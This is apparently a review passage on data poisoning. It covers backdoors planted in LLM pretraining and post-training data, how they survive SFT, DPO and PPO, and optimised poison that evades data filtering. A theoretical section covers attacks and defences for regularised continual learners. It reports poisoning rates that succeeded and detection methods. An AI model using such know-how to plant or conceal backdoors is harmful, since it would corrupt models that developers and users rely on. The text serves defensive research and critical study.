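Companies turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. An attacker who poisons web pages needs the backdoor to survive both stages.

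*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoning survives later training in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. It used four kinds of attack, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish (denial of service), favour certain claims (belief manipulation), reveal text it should keep private (prompt stealing) or comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking). When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO. Denial of service had a measurable effect even when only 0.001% was poisoned.

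The exception was jailbreaking, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). This makes sense because post-training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, which directly counteract a jailbreaking backdoor even though they lack the trigger. Ordinary post-training includes little that would change how the model responds to a meaningless trigger phrase, so it does less to counteract the denial-of-service backdoor.

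A result from Souly and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained their poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training against the German backdoor. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 brought its success rate in Pythia close to zero. However, their training data targeted the unwanted behaviour, which a company can do only if it knows roughly what the backdoor does.

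The evidence on model size is mixed. Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models, but Hubinger's team planted them after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues trained models of all sizes on the same amount of text, so their larger models had less text per parameter than usual.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the question from chatbots to AI agents, models that can act through software tools. It examines whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent carry out a particular action even after all of its later training. The paper cites Souly and colleagues as evidence that poison survives SFT and DPO, but they write that their pretraining attacks did not persist.

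### Poison at successive stages

Attackers can also poison the later stages, because companies often buy post-training data from outside suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers at up to three stages. The first poisons the SFT data, so that the model answers harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. The second swaps the better and worse answers in DPO pairs whose prompt contains the trigger. The third does the same to the data for a reward model, which scores answers during a later stage of reinforcement learning with PPO.

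The experiments used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the SFT refusals, about 90 of 24,500 total examples, gave a success rate above 90% right after SFT. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought it close to zero. The table shows results for the smallest model when the attacker could also poison DPO. The SFT percentages are of the 4,500 refusals, and the DPO percentages are of the preference pairs.

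| SFT poison | DPO poison | Success after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive and conclude that an attacker should split a fixed budget between the stages. However, the success rates are not additive, since SFT poison achieved nothing after clean DPO but helped when DPO was also poisoned. The gain from splitting the budget is also small, from 92.8% to 100%, although the attack took effect sooner. The budgets are hard to compare, because 1% of one dataset may be many more examples than 1% of the other.

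The interaction was clearer with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself, and poisoning only the SFT data before clean PPO also had almost no effect. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest Qwen model.

The paper presents this as evidence that clean preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor, so that later poison can revive it. But in these two-stage tests, the second batch of poisoned data is introduced during the same training that would otherwise remove the backdoor, so it may prevent the removal instead of reversing it. A three-stage test can distinguish between these explanations. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, the later poison did not revive the backdoor. A backdoor planted during DPO did survive into poisoned PPO.

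These results all come from a single attacker who uses the same trigger at every stage, although the abstract describes several collaborating adversaries. In a separate test, the attackers had different triggers and didn't know about each other. When both SFT and DPO were poisoned, the average quality score of Llama's answers to harmful requests was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Scores with both triggers in the prompt were about the same as with the DPO trigger alone. Independent attackers therefore gain little from each other, and the last one has the most influence.

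### Simple poison and optimised poison

In all the language-model attacks above, the training examples openly display the behaviour the attacker wants. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) instead used gradients to optimise the poisoned text. The models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The aim is the same as in *Witches' Brew*, where altered photographs have the effect of a mislabelled image that the victim never sees.

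The method is meant for a dataset's owner, who can query a suspicious model with the secret prompt to find out whether it trained on the data. In models pretrained from scratch, poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough, and performance on standard benchmarks did not suffer. The method worked in the closest test so far of an optimised batch method under nearly single-pass training.

It is less clear how well this would serve an attacker. Bouaziz and colleagues report that the owner could detect the secret with $p < 10^{-55}$, so a model trained without the poisoned data would almost never produce such a match by chance. A p-value this low does not imply a high success rate. If a secret response consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability of guessing 12 of them correctly is about $10^{-56}$. A few partly correct responses can therefore prove that a model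 trained on the data, but an attacker usually needs the whole response to be right.

Simple poison has an advantage when the victim model trains on each document only once. A document that displays the unwanted behaviour pushes the model towards it whatever the model's current parameters are. Optimised text has this effect only while the victim responds to it much as the attacker's surrogate model did, so it can stop working as the victim's parameters change. The evidence at scale also favours simple poison, which worked with 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

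Optimised poison is mainly useful for avoiding detection. Searching the data for gibberish or for answers to harmful requests could reveal simple poison, and removing a few hundred documents might stop the attack. The same search would miss the secret prompts and responses of Bouaziz and colleagues, because they are not in the data.

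## What theory says about poisoning a continual learner

The experiments so far do not show whether a better defence would have stopped the attacks. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan study this question for learners that use regularisation. They ask when such a learner still converges, meaning its error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows, even though an attacker poisons some of those tasks.

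### A game repeated at every task

On each task $t$, the learner starts from its old parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ and minimises the new loss plus a penalty for moving:

$$\theta_t \in \arg\min_\theta\Big\{L_t(\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{t-1})^\top\Omega_t\,(\theta-\theta_{t-1})\Big\}$$

The matrix $\Omega_t$ sets how stiffly the learner resists movement in each direction. EWC is one way of choosing it. The attacker adds a perturbation $\eta_t$ to the task's data, and the two sides play a zero-sum game:

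$$\min_{\Omega_t}\;\max_{\eta_t}\; R_t(\theta_t)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\eta_t\|^2\le M$$

$R_t$ is the excess risk, the model's expected loss over all tasks so far minus the lowest that any single model could reach. Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways, where $T$ is the total number of tasks and $K$ the number of poisoned ones:

- An attack is frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if $K$ stays below some fixed number however large $T$ gets.
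- It is unbounded if the budget $M$ for each poisoned task grows at least in proportion to $T$, and bounded if $M$ grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the perturbation has a non-zero average, given what the attacker knows when choosing it. Non-shifted noise averages zero, but the attacker still chooses the directions in which it is large.

| Poisoned tasks | Budget | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
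| Frequent | Any | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Non-shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, with a penalty designed to speed it up |
| Infrequent | Any | Either | Convergence, if the learner detects large attacks and undoes them |

These are growth rates, so they can't classify a single experiment. Ten poisoned tasks out of 100 could be the start of a frequent attack or the whole of an infrequent one.

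### What the attacker optimises

Neither side can compute $R_t$, because it depends on the true distribution of every task and the old data is gone. Hu and Duan replace it with a second-order approximation of a single update. For non-shifted noise, the attacker maximises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top P_t\,u\big],\qquad u=(H_t+\Omega_t)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta z}L_t\;\eta_t,\qquad P_t=H_1+\dots+H_t$$

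where $H_t$ is the Hessian of task $t$'s loss. Apart from its sign, $u$ is the distance the poison moves the parameters, which comes from the implicit gradient of the bilevel attacks with the penalty added to the Hessian. $P_t$ converts this movement into extra loss over all the tasks so far. The attacker does best by putting the whole budget into the one direction in which a unit of noise does the most harm.

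The attacker therefore needs only the running sum $P_t$, not the old examples. An attacker who has watched every task could keep this sum up to date, and a white-box attacker could probably estimate it from the importance values that EWC stores.

The formula is exact for linear regression with poisoned labels. For neural networks, it leaves out terms that may be as large as those it keeps. Hu and Duan expect the omitted terms to be small because very large networks tend to stay close to their starting parameters. The attacker also considers only the current update, not later tasks.

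### When no penalty is enough

The main negative result is that, for some problem instances, no learner of this kind is guaranteed to converge under frequent attacks if the noise is shifted or unbounded. This is true even when all the tasks have the same clean distribution.

The proof uses a version of the running mean. Each task supplies one reading $z_t$, equal to the true value $w^*$ plus ordinary noise, and the learner updates its estimate:

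$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)\,z_t$$

A stiffer penalty makes $c_t$ closer to 1. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every reading, the average error after $T$ tasks is

$$\Delta + c_1c_2\cdots c_T\,(w_0-w^*-\Delta)$$

If the product of the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the estimate ends up wrong by $\Delta$. Otherwise, the learner never gets rid of its initial error, even without an attack. When the true value is 0 and the attacker adds 2, a strong penalty only makes the estimate take longer to reach 2.

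The learner cannot tell the poisoned readings from honest readings of a source whose true value is 2, because the two would look exactly the same. Neither could any other algorithm without some clean data or other outside information. The attacker can add a constant without knowing anything about the model.

For non-shifted noise with variance $M$, the learner does best by weighting all $T$ readings equally, but its squared error is still at least $M/T$. This bound does not shrink if the variance grows in proportion to the number of tasks. It is 1 for 100 tasks with a variance of 100, and also for 10,000 tasks with a variance of 10,000. An attacker who alters images in tasks of a fixed size cannot keep raising the variance this way, because pixels have a fixed range, so only the result on shifted noise matters for such data.

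The abstract claims that no defence succeeds when the attacker poisons a constant fraction of tasks in these ways. The proof is narrower because it assumes the attacker poisons every task, though it extends to smaller fractions if the learner fixes its penalties in advance. The final estimate is then a weighted average of the readings, so an attacker who poisons the 10% of tasks with the most weight moves it by at least $\Delta/10$ in the long run. But this guarantees only a tenth of the damage from poisoning every task, and a learner that gave less weight to outlying tasks might limit the damage further.

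A learner that fails to converge can still have a small error, and the worst-case bounds of Bose and colleagues are useful in that case.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied a batch version of the problem. Their learner receives many datasets of $m$ examples each, and an attacker controls a fraction $\alpha$ of the datasets. For some data distributions, the attacker can keep the error above $\alpha/(8m)$ with probability greater than 1/20, however many datasets the learner collects. But if the attacker controls fewer than half of the datasets, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error by increasing $m$.

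To do this, the learner compares every dataset with every other and keeps those that resemble at least half of the rest. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that training on all the data merged together is not robust. A continual learner that deletes each task's data cannot make these comparisons directly. Hu and Duan's proof, however, covers the worst case, with one example per task and every task poisoned, so it provides little information about a learner that has many examples per task and a minority of tasks poisoned.

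### Undoing suspicious updates

If the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the learner can try to detect them. An unusually large update is an obvious warning sign, but a clean task can also cause one by correcting earlier damage.

Suppose the running mean moves a tenth of the way towards each reading, and honest readings are all 0. If an earlier attack has left the estimate at 5, the next two honest readings move it by −0.5 and −0.45. If the estimate is 0 and an honest reading is followed by a poisoned one of 5, the movements are 0 and 0.5. The latest update is almost the same size in both cases, although the latest reading is honest in the first and poisoned in the second.

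The learner can distinguish the two cases by subtracting 0.9 times the previous movement from the latest one, which gives 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The result is always a tenth of the difference between the last two readings, whatever the estimate was before them. Hu and Duan do the same in many dimensions, using matrices to cancel the influence of older tasks. When the score is too high, the learner restores the model from before both tasks, because it cannot identify which one was poisoned. The activation-based detector described earlier also restores a saved model, but it checks each task separately.

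For $K$ poisoned tasks among $T$, the excess risk is at most of order $K^2/T$ when the probability of false alarms is fixed. If $K$ doubles, $T$ must therefore quadruple to keep the same bound. The proof assumes linear regression with the same true parameters in every task, an attacker who changes only labels, and data that keeps providing information about every parameter. It also assumes a penalty that adds up the curvature of all earlier tasks, much as EWC does. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had shown that, without an attack, a well-chosen penalty of this type matches the error rate of training on all the tasks together.

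The defense may be weak against consecutive attacks. Two poisoned readings of 5 in a row do not differ, so their score is 0. The first would raise the alarm, but after restoring the old model the learner apparently needs two new updates before it can compare again. An attacker who repeats the same shift over several tasks might therefore have some of these attacks go undetected. The proof bounds an undetected attack by its effect on the next score and does not appear to cover a second attack that cancels this effect.

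### Protecting sensitive directions

Restoring old models does not help when nearly every task is poisoned, because the learner would discard almost everything. If the noise is bounded and averages zero, the learner can still converge, and the defence is meant to make it converge faster.

In linear regression, let $g_j$ be the curvature of the task's total loss in direction $j$ and $\ell_j$ the stiffness of the penalty on the same scale. An attacker who spends the whole budget on this direction adds the following to the squared error of the parameters:

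$$\frac{M\,g_j}{(g_j+\ell_j)^2}$$

Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and another has 0.01. Without a penalty, the attack does damage $M$ in the first direction and $100M$ in the second, where the data hardly constrains the model. A penalty with a stiffness of 0.1 in both directions reduces the damage to $0.83M$ in each, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one. But with this penalty, the learner keeps 91% of its old error in the second direction after each task, and 9% in the first. Hu and Duan derive the stiffness that best balances the attack, the ordinary noise and the error left from earlier tasks.

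In a special case, they compare this with the penalty from Zhao and colleagues. The part of the error due to the attack shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ with both penalties, so any advantage is a constant factor. If we ignore ordinary noise, this part is about $100M/T$ for the older penalty in the example. For the new one, it is about $3.3M/T$ if the remaining error is split evenly between the two directions, but close to $100M/T$ if nearly all of it is in the weak direction. The second case seems more likely in the long run, because the model learns more slowly in the weak direction.

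The theory also measures errors in the parameters, not in the predictions. If test inputs vary as little in the weak direction as the training data does, a large parameter error there has little effect on predictions.

It is unclear how much adjusting the penalty to each direction helps in practice. Zhao and colleagues prove that a uniform penalty can be arbitrarily worse. But *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) cites several experimental studies, none involving this attack, in which uniform penalties did about as well as those based on Fisher information.

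### Tests on 100 tasks

Hu and Duan shuffled the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and divided each set into 100 tasks of 500 images. For CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear classifier on 768 features from a frozen, pretrained vision network. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network from scratch. In both cases, they made ten passes over each task.

In the first test, the attacker poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks. The learner flagged an attack when the score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores, a practical substitute for the threshold in the proof. It detected all ten attacks on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 its accuracy stayed close to that of a learner that was not attacked. Unprotected EWC and iCaRL improved more slowly. iCaRL did better than EWC, probably because it also trained on stored examples from clean tasks.

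These attacks were easy to notice. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to every feature of every training example in a poisoned task, so a simple check of the average feature values might have caught the change. Someone who only supplies images could not make this change directly.

In the second test, on CIFAR-100, the attacker could poison every task with non-shifted noise and a budget of $M = 2{,}000$. iCaRL now did much worse than EWC, and the penalty designed for this attack did better than both. Hu and Duan attribute iCaRL's result to its lack of a penalty. Another likely reason is that its stored examples also came from poisoned tasks.

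The two attacks differed in kind and size as well as frequency, so the change in ranking does not show the effect of frequency alone. Measured the same way as $M$, the shift per poisoned task was about 19,000 times as large in the first test as in the second.

### From linear models to deep networks

The simplifying assumptions limit the positive results more than the negative one. A single simple counterexample rules out any general guarantee, including one that covers harder problems as well. The reasoning behind the negative result also does not depend on linearity, because a deep network that receives consistently shifted data has no more information about the truth than a running mean does.

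The guarantees for the defences are much harder to extend. These experiments divide images randomly, so every task has the same distribution and the setup resembles a batch dataset split into parts. The detection score includes the difference between the best parameters for consecutive tasks, so a clean task with new classes, as in split MNIST, could trigger a false detection.

Linear theory describes a neural network best when training barely changes its features. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, varied how much a network's features changed during training on split CIFAR-10. Forgetting was low when the features changed little, but it rose sharply once the change passed a certain level. Final accuracy was best near that level. The theory is therefore more trustworthy for a linear classifier on frozen features than for a network that forgets heavily.

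Assuming that the attacker knows the current model and data is less of a problem for the defences, because a guarantee against a well-informed attacker also covers one who knows less. But in all of this work the attacker aims to raise the overall loss, so even a proof that a network's loss converges would not rule out a backdoor.
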